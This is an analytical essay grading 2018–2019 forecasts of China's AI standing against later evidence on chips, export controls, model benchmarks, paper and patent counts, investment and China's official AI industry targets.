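Allen took his talent figures from a study by Tsinghua University in Beijing. It counted 18,232 AI specialists in China and 28,536 in the United States, but ranked only 977 of the Chinese specialists as top talent, against 5,518 of the Americans. Ding's source had counted 39,200 experts in China and 78,700 in the United States, which shows how much these totals depend on who counts as an expert. Lee thought the shortage of top talent was no great barrier. Some researchers at leading Western institutions agreed, because other groups quickly reproduce each breakthrough. Many of the people Allen met in China expected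 the shortage to be a handicap.

Technical standards are shared specifications that let different companies' products work together. A company can collect fees from everyone who uses a standard that requires its patents. Chinese companies had recently won hundreds of such patents in 5G mobile networks and hoped to repeat this in AI. Software frameworks are libraries of ready-made code for building and training neural networks. The popular ones, including Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, came from American companies. SenseTime, a Chinese face-recognition company, had built its own framework, Parrots, but none of the computer scientists Allen met outside the company had heard of it.

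China's dependence on foreign semiconductors was its most dangerous weakness, because another government could exploit it. Even DJI, which sold 74 percent of the world's consumer drones, got about 35 percent of its materials by cost from the United States, mostly chips. ZTE, a profitable Chinese maker of telephone equipment, quickly came close to bankruptcy when the US government cut off its supply of American parts.

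Allen concluded from this that, apart from military uses, the future focus of national competition in AI was "likely" to be the semiconductor industry. He reasoned that more and more applications would either need massive datasets or produce their own data through simulation, and that both would be limited by how much computing a developer could afford. He published this on 6 February 2019, eight days before OpenAI announced GPT-2, the language model that first drew wide attention to what larger networks could write. He does not mention language models, but his reasoning about computing power applied well to them.

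### Old factories and new chips

Allen was optimistic about Chinese AI chips. Engineers name each generation of chip manufacturing by a length in nanometres, and a smaller number generally means more transistors on a chip and less electricity per calculation. SMIC, China's most advanced manufacturer, was only introducing a 14-nanometre process in 2019, five years after Intel and Samsung. This lag would be a serious handicap in most markets for advanced chips, but Allen thought it might not be in AI.

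The standard chip for AI work was the graphics processing unit, or GPU, originally designed to draw images. A chip designed only for neural networks can leave out a GPU's other functions. Google's first such chip, the Tensor Processing Unit, used a 28-nanometre process that was already widely available in China, and Google claimed that it ran AI workloads 15 to 30 times faster than GPUs of the time. Chinese companies had an opening if good design could make up for older manufacturing technology. Allen judged China's prospects in AI chips "strong", and likely stronger than in semiconductors overall.

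The example was weaker evidence than it seemed. Google built that first chip to run networks that were already trained, and Ding describes only the second generation as training them. Training became the most demanding job in the field. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the GPU market, also added circuits specialised for neural networks to its own chips and had them manufactured on newer processes. Buyers then no longer had to choose between a specialised design and a chip made on a modern process.

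Allen also forecast, more broadly, that China was unlikely to stagnate as the Soviet Union had. Both countries took technology from abroad, legally and illegally. But the Soviet Union gave overwhelming priority to military uses of imported chip-making equipment well into the 1980s, so its civilian industry never became large enough to compete. China used foreign technology to build companies that could sell on world markets. This argument is more about institutions than resources, and it has held up better than any of the arguments based on total talent, data or chips.

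### Computing power becomes the main constraint

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. From about 2020, researchers found that its errors fell in a fairly regular way as they increased the size of the network, the amount of text and the amount of computation together. Developers responded with far larger training runs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A run of that size uses thousands of advanced chips for months.

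Hardware was therefore the most important driver and deserved more weight than Ding gave it, but correcting the weight would have made the index's forecast worse. If hardware counts five times as much as each other driver, China's score falls from 17 to about 11 and the American score rises from 33 to about 39. China then has less than a third of the American total, which would lead a reader to expect it to be much further behind than it turned out to be.

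Talent, data and chips limit a follower less than they limit a leader. The first group to build a new type of system has to run the failed experiments, while later groups know that it can be done and often roughly how. Ding had written that Chinese researchers could quickly replicate the most advanced algorithms developed anywhere, and Allen had heard the same from Western researchers, but Ding's index did not include this ability.

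The early signs of Chinese strength in computing were also misleading. Ding noted that China had 159 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in June 2017, compared with 168 in the United States, and took this as a sign that China could catch up in AI hardware. Allen described SenseTime's network of 15,000 GPUs. But China had no major designer or manufacturer of advanced GPUs. Nvidia designed most of the world's supply, and TSMC manufactured it in Taiwan. China could buy a great deal of computing power, but it could lose access if a foreign government changed its rules.

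### The export controls and Chinese chips

Washington tightened its technology restrictions on China in stages. According to Fudan University researchers, the first Trump administration targeted particular companies and transactions, such as those involving Huawei. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted a whole category of technology, requiring American companies to get a licence before selling China the most powerful AI chips or much of the equipment for making advanced ones. Nvidia designed slower versions that stayed within the limits, and in October 2023 Washington banned those too. In December 2024 it also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it working.

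The second Trump administration partly reversed course. In 2025 it blocked and then allowed sales of the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed for China. That December, the president announced that he would also permit sales of the much more powerful H200.

Chinese manufacturers advanced under the controls. Allen had reported that SMIC hoped to reach 7 nanometres in the early 2020s, and in August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. TSMC had made a 7-nanometre phone processor for Huawei in 2018, so SMIC was still five years behind the leaders, as it had been at 14 nanometres.

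By summer 2026 Huawei was making up for weaker chips by using more of them. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai it presented the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links 8,192 of its AI chips into one system. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* calls this an expensive but workable way to train models, and a much less effective way to cut the cost of running them for customers. Projections in Congress put a Chinese equivalent of Nvidia's H200 in 2028, about four years after the H200 began shipping. Ding had written in 2018 that catching up in AI hardware might take a long time, if it happened at all, and that was still a fair description eight years later.

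People still disagree about whether the controls worked. Supporters say that a gap of two chip generations is what they wanted. Critics answer that Chinese developers have adapted by training models in data centres abroad, linking chips into larger systems and writing more efficient software, and that these adaptations will outlast the controls. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that limited access to computing power constrained Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups, and blamed both the controls and a shortage of capital. His testimony suggests that the controls alone do not explain the American lead. The evidence is stronger that chips became the main subject of AI policy between the two countries, as Allen had expected.

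### DeepSeek and Kimi

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on about 2,000 of the slower Nvidia chips that Washington banned in October 2023. It then taught the model to reason by having it write several answers to each problem, scoring them by fixed rules, and reinforcing the better ones. This saved the cost of labelled examples and of a second model to act as critic. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, large American technology companies temporarily lost more than a trillion dollars in market value after the release.

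R1 did take less computation to train than a comparable American model. Epoch AI estimates that it took 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the American company Anthropic released a month later, took about eight times as many and scored only slightly higher on Epoch's index of general capability, 142 against 139.

The Hoover Institution (2026) called DeepSeek a strategic shock because it overturned the American assumption that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale. Neither Allen nor Ding had claimed that China couldn't, so their readers had less reason to be surprised. Lewis's forecast turned out worst. He had written that China's surge in innovation "will likely slow" relative to the United States as Xi Jinping's government took more control of the economy. That looked right in early 2024, when Chinese developers still had no language model as good as GPT-4,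 which was almost a year old, but by 2026 they were only months behind American developers.

Lewis's reasoning held up better than his forecast. He thought markets would develop AI more effectively than central planning, and DeepSeek, which grew out of a privately owned hedge fund, fits that view. He seems to have wrongly assumed that the state's growing control would reach such companies quickly enough to slow them down.

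DeepSeek was soon one of many strong Chinese developers. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) counted at least seven with formidable open-weight systems in June 2026. The next month Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3. *China's Mythos Moment*, an article in the ChinaTalk newsletter, presented K3 as evidence that China was getting close to Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest models. Jie Tang, a cofounder of the Chinese company Z.ai, had predicted in June that China would have a model on a par with Mythos by the end of the year.

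Open-weight models also changed one of the four weaknesses Allen identified, in software frameworks. American companies still control the main frameworks, but developers now often build on a finished model, and many of the good, cheap ones are Chinese. The Record reported in November 2026 that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were among the American companies using Chinese models (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*).

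### How far behind are Chinese models?

The research programme SPAR (2026) found in March of that year that the gap varied almost fivefold depending on the metric. Four differences explain most of this variation: what testers ask the models to do, how they decide that one model has caught up with another, what unit they use, and which models they include.

The smallest gap comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In February 2025 DeepSeek-R1 had 1,400 points and the best American model 1,405. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. A formula converts a lead of d points into an expected share of the votes:

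Expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a lead of 39 points, the American model should win about 56 percent of its votes against the Chinese one. In February 2025 that share was below 51 percent. Stanford HAI also expresses the 39 points as a gap of 2.7 percent, but that percentage has no useful meaning, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut it to 1.6 percent without changing any votes.

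Arena probably makes models look closer in ability than they are. Several models can answer many everyday questions well, and voters then choose on style. Stanford HAI also cites research by Singh and colleagues (2025) suggesting that some companies gain by testing several versions privately and by training on data from the site.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, into one index and uses it to measure how many months Chinese models are behind American ones. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model and finds the last date on which the best American model was no better. The gap averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025 and never fell below four. It was largest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, 14 months after GPT-4's release. When Arena voters could hardly tell R1 from its best American rival, China was still at least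 four months behind on Epoch's index.

Epoch AI estimated that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models, which were Chinese, trailed the best closed models by four months on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier seven months, because Epoch had changed the test. It now counted an open model as having caught up if, given the uncertainty in the scores, there was at least a 5 percent chance that it was better. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the gap grew to six months. Open models scored 8 points lower on average, which is about seven months of progress at the roughly 14 points a year the best models have been gaining.

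Chan gave Congress a similar estimate, that Chinese models were "several months or more" behind. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap was 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and from 10 to 15 percent on average over the previous year. This estimate measures a gap in benchmark scores, so it isn't comparable with the 2.7 percent from Arena.

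The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models itself. Independent testing matters because SPAR found that laboratories report scores about 5 percentage points higher than independent testers do, a gap that doesn't differ significantly between American and Chinese laboratories. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's best model trailed the best American models on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. These tasks are harder than most of what people ask on Arena and closer to what governments worry about.

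All these measures cover only models that outsiders can test. Epoch warns that leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable systems, and that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Both suggest that the real gap is larger than the published one. Unreleased models became a more important part of that gap in autumn 2026. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies held models far more powerful than anything they sold. Chinese laboratories may be holding models back too, but they have mostly competed by releasing their best work. A lag of four to seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate for public models in the first half of 2026, but it is probably too low for the strongest models, released or not.

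### Grades

The grades below are new. Probabilities come from the conversion table for words such as "likely". A dash marks a claim with no probability, either because it described conditions at the time or because its wording was too weak to score. Allen's five-year forecast was conditional on no major change in American policy to increase competitiveness. That condition failed in August 2022, when President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which included about $52 billion for the American semiconductor industry. Demchak's forecast is graded simply "wrong", but the export controls may have contributed to that outcome.

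| Claim | Probability | Test | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, 2018: China has about half of America's AI capability | – | A measure of national capability in 2018 | Not gradable; none existed |
| Ding, 2018: catching up in AI hardware may take a long time, if it happens | – | Chinese AI chips equal to the best foreign ones | Not gradable ("may"); they were still two generations behind in 2026 |
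| Qi Lu, reported by Ding, 2018: China's data will outweigh its other deficits | 0.95 | A Chinese model leads on a broad measure of capability in December 2026 | Wrong |
| Lewis, 2018: China has no data advantage | – | Chinese developers have more of the data that the leading AI systems need | Right for language models |
| Lewis, 2018: Chinese innovation will likely slow relative to the United States | 0.75 | The lag behind the best American models is growing by 2026 | Wrong |
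| Demchak, 2018: democracies are on trend to lose their advantage in speed | 0.75 | Chinese developers reach new levels of capability first by December 2026 | Wrong |
| Allen, 2019: China is weak in top talent, standards, frameworks and chips | – | Conditions in 2019 | Right |
| Allen, 2019: competition will likely focus on semiconductors | 0.75 | Chips are the main object of American AI restrictions on China | Right |
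| Allen, 2019: prospects for Chinese AI chips are strong, helped by older processes | – | Chinese companies sell AI chips in quantity, and these match the best GPUs despite older processes | Partly right; the first part only |
| Allen, 2019: Soviet-style stagnation is unlikely | 0.20 that it happens | China falls further behind each year | Right |
| Allen, 2019: within five years China gains a lasting edge in many AI applications and narrows the gap in many types of chip | 0.75 | Market shares and manufacturing processes in February 2024 | Not gradable; the condition failed |

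## Forecasts drawn from counts of papers, patents and investment

Ding and Allen looked at the resources available to Chinese developers. Other forecasters counted what China was already producing or attracting, mainly research papers, patents and investment in start-ups, and extended the recent trend into the future. This method assumes the trend will continue, but it doesn't require a theory of what makes AI research succeed.

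The clearest example is *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, published in March 2019 by the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research laboratory in Seattle. Cady and Etzioni analysed more than two million papers and projected that China would pass the United States in the most-cited 50 percent of papers in 2019, the most-cited 10 percent in 2020 and the most-cited 1 percent by 2025. The projection qualifies for grading, although the institute isn't a think tank, because the Center for Data Innovation's *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, a think-tank report from later in 2019, repeats the last two dates.

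### How the projection worked

Cady and Etzioni took the papers that Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of scholarly publications, classed as artificial intelligence and ranked each year's papers by citations. They then counted how many near the top had an author at a Chinese or American institution. They assigned institutions to countries mostly by web address, treating .edu and .com as American and .cn and .hk as Chinese. They also treated an institution as Chinese if its name included certain cities. A paper with authors in both countries counted for both.

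These rules caused some errors. Alibaba counted as American because its address ends in .com, and GeekWire noted that an earlier version of its story had listed Nanyang Technological University, in Singapore, as Chinese. The .com problem was small, since fewer than 2 percent of Chinese papers had any author with such an address.

The American share of the top 10 percent had fallen from 47 percent in 1982 to 29 percent in 2018, while the Chinese share had climbed to 26.5 percent. Cady and Etzioni fitted a straight line to each country's last five years and extended both lines until they met. With straight lines, the wait is simple to calculate:

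Years to crossing = current gap / yearly narrowing of the gap

The lines met in early 2020, so the gap of 2.5 points was closing at roughly 1.25 points a year. At half that speed, they would have met in 2022. The crossing for the top 1 percent was further off, so a similar error in the slope would have moved that date by several years.

Kai-Fu Lee thought the dates were too early. He told MIT Technology Review, "There's definitely momentum, but the time horizon is farther out." He said that the United States still had the vast majority of the most influential scientists, and asked whether deep learning would have existed without Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of its pioneers. Cady and Etzioni conceded that the United States was firmly ahead in best-paper awards. Lee gave no date, so nobody can grade his view, but his objection was reasonable because the method didn't account for who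 wrote the papers.

Extrapolating a trend can also produce large errors. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) puts China's share of the world's AI papers at 18.3 percent in 2005 and 28.7 percent in 2010. A straight line through those two points gives 39 percent for 2015, but the actual share was 17 percent. Cady and Etzioni fitted their lines to the years after this reversal, and their method could not have predicted another.

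### Whether the lines crossed on time

The forecast about the most-cited half of papers is easy to grade, although most later studies didn't measure that half. Cady and Etzioni counted more AI papers from China than from the United States in every year since 2006. By 2019 China also had about as many papers as the United States near the top of the citation ranking, so it almost certainly had more in the top half.

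The best evidence on the top 10 percent of most-cited AI papers is a count by the newspaper Nikkei and the scientific publisher Elsevier. KrASIA's *China trounces US in AI research output and quality* reports that China moved ahead in 2019 and had 7,401 of these papers in 2021, about 70 percent more than the United States. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University found the two countries level in the top 5 percent in 2019. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research* used OpenAlex, the open database that succeeded Microsoft's, and found China ahead in the top 10 percent by 2022.

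The only sign of a delay comes from the institute itself, in a May 2021 follow-up by Etzioni and Jiangjiang Yang that CSET cites. Its title, *China is closing in on the US in AI research*, suggests that the lines had not yet crossed in the institute's own data. If so, the forecast was right on Elsevier's count, but on the institute's count the crossing came at least slightly later than forecast.

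The top 1 percent is harder to judge because papers from 2025 have had little time to collect citations. Hung gives China about 48 percent of high-impact AI papers that year and the United States 13 to 14 percent, but calls the 2025 data provisional. His quality figures also need some caution. He finds that Chinese papers overtook American ones in citations per paper around 2018 or 2019, but the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at CSET, finds that among English-language papers from 2019 to 2024, American papers averaged 33.9 citations and Chinese papers 22.3.

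ETO's figures suggest that the two countries were much closer at the top. China had 33 percent of the most-cited tenth of papers in those years and the United States 24 percent, but the American papers in that group averaged 153 citations and the Chinese papers 115. China's total citations in the group were therefore only 4 percent higher. The United States probably had a larger share of the top 1 percent than of the top 10 percent, and may still have led in the top 1 percent for part of the period.

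The 2026 AI Index from Stanford HAI counts the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year. In 2021 the United States had 64 of them and China had 33. In 2024 the United States had 46 and China had 41. A paper with authors in several countries counts for each country. There were about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, so the top 1 percent contains about 2,580 papers, and a narrow American lead in the top 100 is compatible with a Chinese lead in that larger group.

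Even that lead depends on counting Hong Kong as part of China. Cady and Etzioni did so, but Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 of the top 100 papers in 2024. Some of those 15 probably have mainland authors too and are already included in the mainland's 41, so the combined total is between 41 and 56. If at least six of the 15 have no mainland author, China was ahead in 2024 by the forecasters' rule. The third date therefore looks right, but the grade is provisional.

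### Why the counts disagree

These are the main results for highly cited papers, along with two broader counts:

| Count | Papers from | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cady and Etzioni, top 10% | 2018 | 26.5% | 29% |
| CSET, top 5% | 2019 | level | level |
| CSET, 13 leading AI conferences | 2019 | 31% | 51% |
| Elsevier, reported by KrASIA, top 10% | 2021 | 7,401 papers | about 4,350 papers |
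| ETO, top 10% | 2019–2024 | 33% | 24% |
| Stanford HAI, share of all citations | 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Stanford HAI, top 100 | 2024 | 41 papers | 46 papers |
| Hung, high-impact papers | 2025 | about 48% | 13–14% |

Some of the differences come from the databases. Stanford HAI gives China 20.6 percent of AI citations, while Digital Watch's *Report shows China outpacing the US and EU in AI research* cites over 40 percent, from a different database, Dimensions. Missing addresses may explain part of this. Stanford HAI couldn't assign a country to 39 percent of the publications from 2024, which lowers every country's share. Another gap is that ETO covers only papers with an English title or abstract, which its *Documentation* attributes to Chinese policies that have made Chinese-language data hard to obtain.

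The results also depend on how joint papers are counted. If a paper has four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France, whole counting gives each country one paper, while fractional counting gives the United States four-sixths of a paper and the other two one-sixth each. Whole counting makes China and the United States look more alike because their joint papers add to both totals. CSET found that such papers made up 24 percent of each country's highly cited work in 2019. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers* used whole counting on OpenAlex and found about twice as many Chinese papers as American ones in 2025. Hung used fractional counting on the same database and found three times as many. The counting rule explains only part of this difference, because the two also define AI papers differently.

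Citation lag is the third source of disagreement. Etzioni told GeekWire that citations are a lagging indicator, because researchers have to read a paper and publish their own before citing it. He concluded that the study probably understated China's influence. But the lag also made his most recent data less reliable. The database dated from February 2019, so papers from 2018 had been out for 14 months at most, and the study relied on estimated citation counts. Poleg waits three years before counting a paper as highly cited, and by that rule nobody can settle the 2025 forecast until 2028.

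Citations are also a flawed measure of quality because researchers everywhere tend to cite people they know, so a country with more researchers gets more citations even if its papers are no better. According to CSET, highly cited Chinese papers received only 35 percent of their citations from outside China. China's rise in the citation rankings therefore partly reflects its growing number of papers.

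### The 2019 scoreboard

The Center for Data Innovation combined many counts into an overall score for each of China, the United States and the European Union. It divided 100 points among indicators in six categories: talent, research, development of companies, adoption, data and hardware. For most indicators, it split the points in proportion to each region's count. For example, China had 219 leading supercomputers, the United States 116 and the European Union 92, so China would get about one point on a two-point indicator. Overall, the United States scored 44.2 points, China 32.3 and the European Union 23.5.

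Nearly all of the American lead came from the development category, which covered start-up funding, acquisitions, companies and patents. The United States scored 14.9 of the category's 25 points and China scored 4.8. Without that category, the United States would have led by 29.3 to 27.5. Several of the development indicators were running totals, including acquisitions since 2000 and patents since 1960, which favoured the country with the older software industry, so the scoreboard measured what American companies had already built better than how fast China was gaining.

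The Center wrote that the order "could change in coming years" because China seemed to be progressing faster than the other two, a statement too weak to score. It also judged that the United States was better placed than its rivals to keep producing leading AI companies. That has held up, since in December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

### Patents

Patent totals make China look dominant. Stanford HAI reports that China accounted for 74 percent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, and the United States for 12 percent. The American share was 43 percent in 2015.

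The Center for Data Innovation warned in 2019 against comparing such totals. Patent offices have different standards, and applicants had also filed in a second jurisdiction for only 4 percent of the AI patents first filed in China, compared with 32 percent of those first filed in the United States. Filing abroad costs money, so companies tend to do it for inventions they think are valuable. Later evidence supports the warning. American patents received 52 percent of later patents' citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese patents received 30 percent. About 44 percent of Chinese AI patents had no citations, compared with 19 percent of American ones.

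Investors do see value in Chinese AI patents, though. *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a research brief from SCCEI, another Stanford centre, describes a study by Hanming Fang and colleagues that measured how much a company's share price rose on the day it received a patent. In both China and the United States, investors valued AI patents more than other patents, and this was also true of patents held by Chinese state-owned companies. The patent totals depend heavily on what counts as an AI patent. The study's classifier found 183,302 Chinese and 48,197 American grants in 2023, a ratio of less than four to one, while Stanford HAI's figures for 2024 give about six to one.

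The two Stanford centres even disagree about which country learns more from the other. SCCEI reports that Chinese inventors cite American patents far more intensively than Americans cite Chinese ones, while Stanford HAI describes the flow as running mostly the other way. SCCEI's account fits better with the large American share of citations, but forecasters should be wary of relying heavily on data that careful researchers interpret in opposite ways.

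### Money for start-ups

Chinese AI start-ups briefly raised more money than American ones. The Center for Data Innovation estimated that they received $8.1 billion in 2017, compared with $6.2 billion for their American competitors. The 2017 funding shares that Ding had used in his index also put China ahead. GeekWire cited these shares, attributing them to the research company CB Insights, and presented them as consistent with the Allen Institute's projection.

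China's lead in start-up funding lasted one year. In 2018 American start-ups raised $10.7 billion and Chinese ones $5.4 billion. According to the 2026 AI Index, private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. This measure is broader than start-up funding and leaves out Chinese state money, so the true difference in resources is smaller, but the United States is clearly ahead.

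Annual investment is a poor basis for forecasts because a few large deals can change it and investors can withdraw within months. Shares of research papers change more slowly, since they depend largely on how many people universities have trained and employed. That may be why a forecast based on papers turned out well while funding figures from the same period were misleading. The Center noted that China had led only in 2017, and sensibly wanted the 2019 figures before drawing a conclusion.

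### From papers to frontier models

Etzioni thought the paper counts mattered for industry. If the United States fell to second place in research, he asked MIT Technology Review, "will the next Google be founded here or in China?" China has since taken the lead in most research counts, but American companies still build the most capable models.

Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, which it selects for technical advances, historical importance or citations. Stanford HAI counts 50 American models from 2025 on the list, 30 Chinese ones and two from Europe. China had about 2.4 times as many AI publications as the United States in 2024, but 60 percent as many notable models in 2025.

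The main reason is that different organisations produce them. Universities and other academic institutions wrote 68 percent of AI publications in 2024, and companies wrote 11 percent. Of the 95 notable models in 2025, companies alone built 87 and academic institutions alone built one. Companies produced 19 of the 100 most-cited papers from 2022, but only six of the 100 from 2024. American laboratories now keep many of their methods secret, so counts of papers leave out that work.

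Chinese and American papers also differed in subject. CSET found that highly cited Chinese work was concentrated in computer vision and in applications to surveillance and industry, while American work was stronger in transformers and in deep reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error. Language models came out of the American specialities. A count of the most-cited 10 percent of papers misses this difference because it weights every paper equally. That group contained about 14,300 papers in 2018, and a paper introducing an invention as important as the transformer would have counted for no more than one reporting a modest improvement in face recognition. Lee's point about Hinton and LeCun was a better guide to this problem than the citation shares.

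Notable models are closer to what governments care about, but counting them doesn't measure the gap either. The list includes specialised systems as well as frontier models, and a country could release 30 good models without any of them being the best. The best Chinese public models were only months behind in 2026, a much smaller gap than one would expect from either the model count or the investment figures.

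### Grades for the counting forecasts

All of these grades are new. Cady and Etzioni used both "poised to" and "likely", so each of their dates gets a probability of 0.75. They also wrote "if current trends continue", but that doesn't make the forecast conditional, because it only restates their method. If all three dates are right, their Brier score is 0.06, which is very good. But three correct dates would be close to a single success, because the top 1 percent of papers is part of the top 10 percent, which is part of the top half. The projection was also the kind of simple rule that outperformed Tetlock's experts, and on Elsevier's count it outperformed Lee.

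| Claim | Probability | Test | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cady and Etzioni, 2019: China passes the United States in the most-cited 50% of papers in 2019 | 0.75 | Share of AI papers from 2019 | Right, inferred from total output and the top 5% and 10% |
| Cady and Etzioni, 2019: China passes it in the top 10% in 2020 | 0.75 | Elsevier's count of AI papers from 2020 | Right; possibly late on the institute's own data |
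| Cady and Etzioni, 2019: China passes it in the top 1% by 2025 | 0.75 | Share of AI papers from 2025, with Hong Kong counted as Chinese | Right, provisionally; citations will not settle until about 2028 |
| Cady and Etzioni, 2019: American obstacles to foreign students and scholars will likely speed up the trend | 0.75 | China gains faster than it would have without the obstacles | Not gradable; the number of AI researchers moving to the United States fell 89% from 2017, but nobody can isolate the effect |
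| Center for Data Innovation, 2019: the order of the United States, China and the European Union could change | – | Order by number of notable models in 2025 | Not gradable ("could"); the order was the same |
| Center for Data Innovation, 2019: China may soon surpass the European Union in developing AI companies | – | Number of notable models in 2025 | Not gradable ("may"); China had 30 and Europe two |
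| Center for Data Innovation, 2019: the United States is best placed to keep developing leading AI companies | – | Home country of the companies with the strongest public models in December 2026 | Right |

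## Official targets repeated as forecasts

Cady and Etzioni worked out for themselves when China would pass the United States, but other forecasters took their dates from governments. A writer can turn an official plan with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030 into a forecast by changing "aims to" to "will". The resulting forecast is sometimes right, because a government can spend money and give orders to meet its goals. But officials also set targets to attract funding or motivate people, and then they may have no strong view about whether anyone will meet them.

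### What the AIDP promised

The AIDP set goals for three dates. For each it gave two sums of money, one for a "core" AI industry and one for related industries whose growth AI would drive. These are the goals as they appear in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017):

| Date | Technology | Core industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion | over 1 trillion |
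| 2025 | Some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | over 400 billion | over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, and the world's primary centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion | over 10 trillion |

Readers often missed the word "some" in the goal for 2025. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017), published the day after the plan, had a headline that dated world leadership five years earlier than the plan did. The actual goal for 2025 was so modest that China had arguably met it already, since the drafters wrote elsewhere in the plan that China led the world in voice and visual recognition.

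The sums of money look easier to check, and by the official count China passed its 2030 goal five years early. In March 2026 the industry minister, Li Lecheng, put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) reports the same total from a ministry official in December 2026, which is probably the 2025 figure repeated.

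### Five ways to count an industry

The plan's list of goals doesn't define the core industry, and Chinese institutions have counted it in very different ways. The most-cited series comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry.

| Year | Core AI industry (billion yuan) | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 51 | Industry ministry |
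| 2019 | about 263 | CAICT, implied by its figure for 2020 |
| 2020 | 303 | CAICT |
| 2022 (June) | over 400 | Industry ministry |
| 2023 | 578 | A report published in June 2024 |
| 2023 | about 729 | CAICT, implied by its figures for 2024 |
| 2024 | over 700 | China Internet Network Information Center |
| 2024 | 908 | CAICT |
| 2025 | over 1,200 | CAICT and the industry ministry |
| 2025 | 4,770 | China Center for Information Industry Development |

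Whether China met its 2020 goal of 150 billion yuan depends on which estimate one accepts. CAICT's figure of 303 billion, which Xinhua reported in January 2021, is twice the goal. But Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020) quotes a vice minister whose figure of 51 billion is a fifth of what CAICT's growth rate implies for 2019, probably because the ministry was using a narrower definition. Xinhua's *China's AI market to reach 71b yuan in 2020* (2019) cites Internet Society of China projections of 50 billion for 2019, almost the same as the vice minister's figure, and 71 billion for 2020, less than half the goal.

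Based on the ministry's figures, China seems to have reached 150 billion yuan about a year late. According to Global Times, an official told a conference that the sector had grown by 700 percent between 2019 and 2022, which is an eightfold rise in three years. If it doubled each year, it was worth about 100 billion yuan in 2020 and 200 billion in 2021. These estimates are consistent with Global Times' *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan* (2022), in which the then minister announced a figure that met the 2025 goal three years early.

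The later figures disagree too. Yan (2024), in *Scale of China's AI industry over 578b yuan in 2023*, cites a report for the 578 billion total. CAICT's yearly industry report, *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), puts the 2024 total at more than 900 billion yuan after growth of 24 percent, which implies a 2023 total about a quarter higher than the one Yan cites. *China's AI Industry Surpasses 700 billion Yuan in 2024* (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, 2025) gives a lower 2024 figure, which is about what 24 percent growth from 578 billion would produce. Two series with different starting points may therefore have been in use at once.

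The choice between these two series doesn't decide whether China has passed a trillion yuan, but it makes the result much closer. Starting from the lower figure for 2023 and applying CAICT's growth rates of 24 and 40 percent gives:

578 × 1.24 × 1.40 ≈ 1,003 billion yuan

Whether to count products that use AI matters more. TechNode's *China holds 15% of global AI firms* (2025) gives CAICT's breakdown for 2024 as 310 billion yuan for infrastructure, 32 billion for models and software frameworks, and 567 billion for applications, a category driven by AI-equipped phones, computers and connected cars. Applying the growth rates in China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026) gives roughly 490, 90 and 690 billion for 2025. If a phone with an AI feature is counted as part of the phone industry, and applications are therefore left out, the 2025 total is about 580 billion, enough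 for the 2025 goal but well short of the 2030 one.

A broader definition gives a much larger estimate of the industry's size. *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030* (Ma, 2026) reports a total of 4.77 trillion yuan for 2025 from another institute under the same ministry. The article calls this the core sector, though the amount is closer to the AIDP's goal for related industries.

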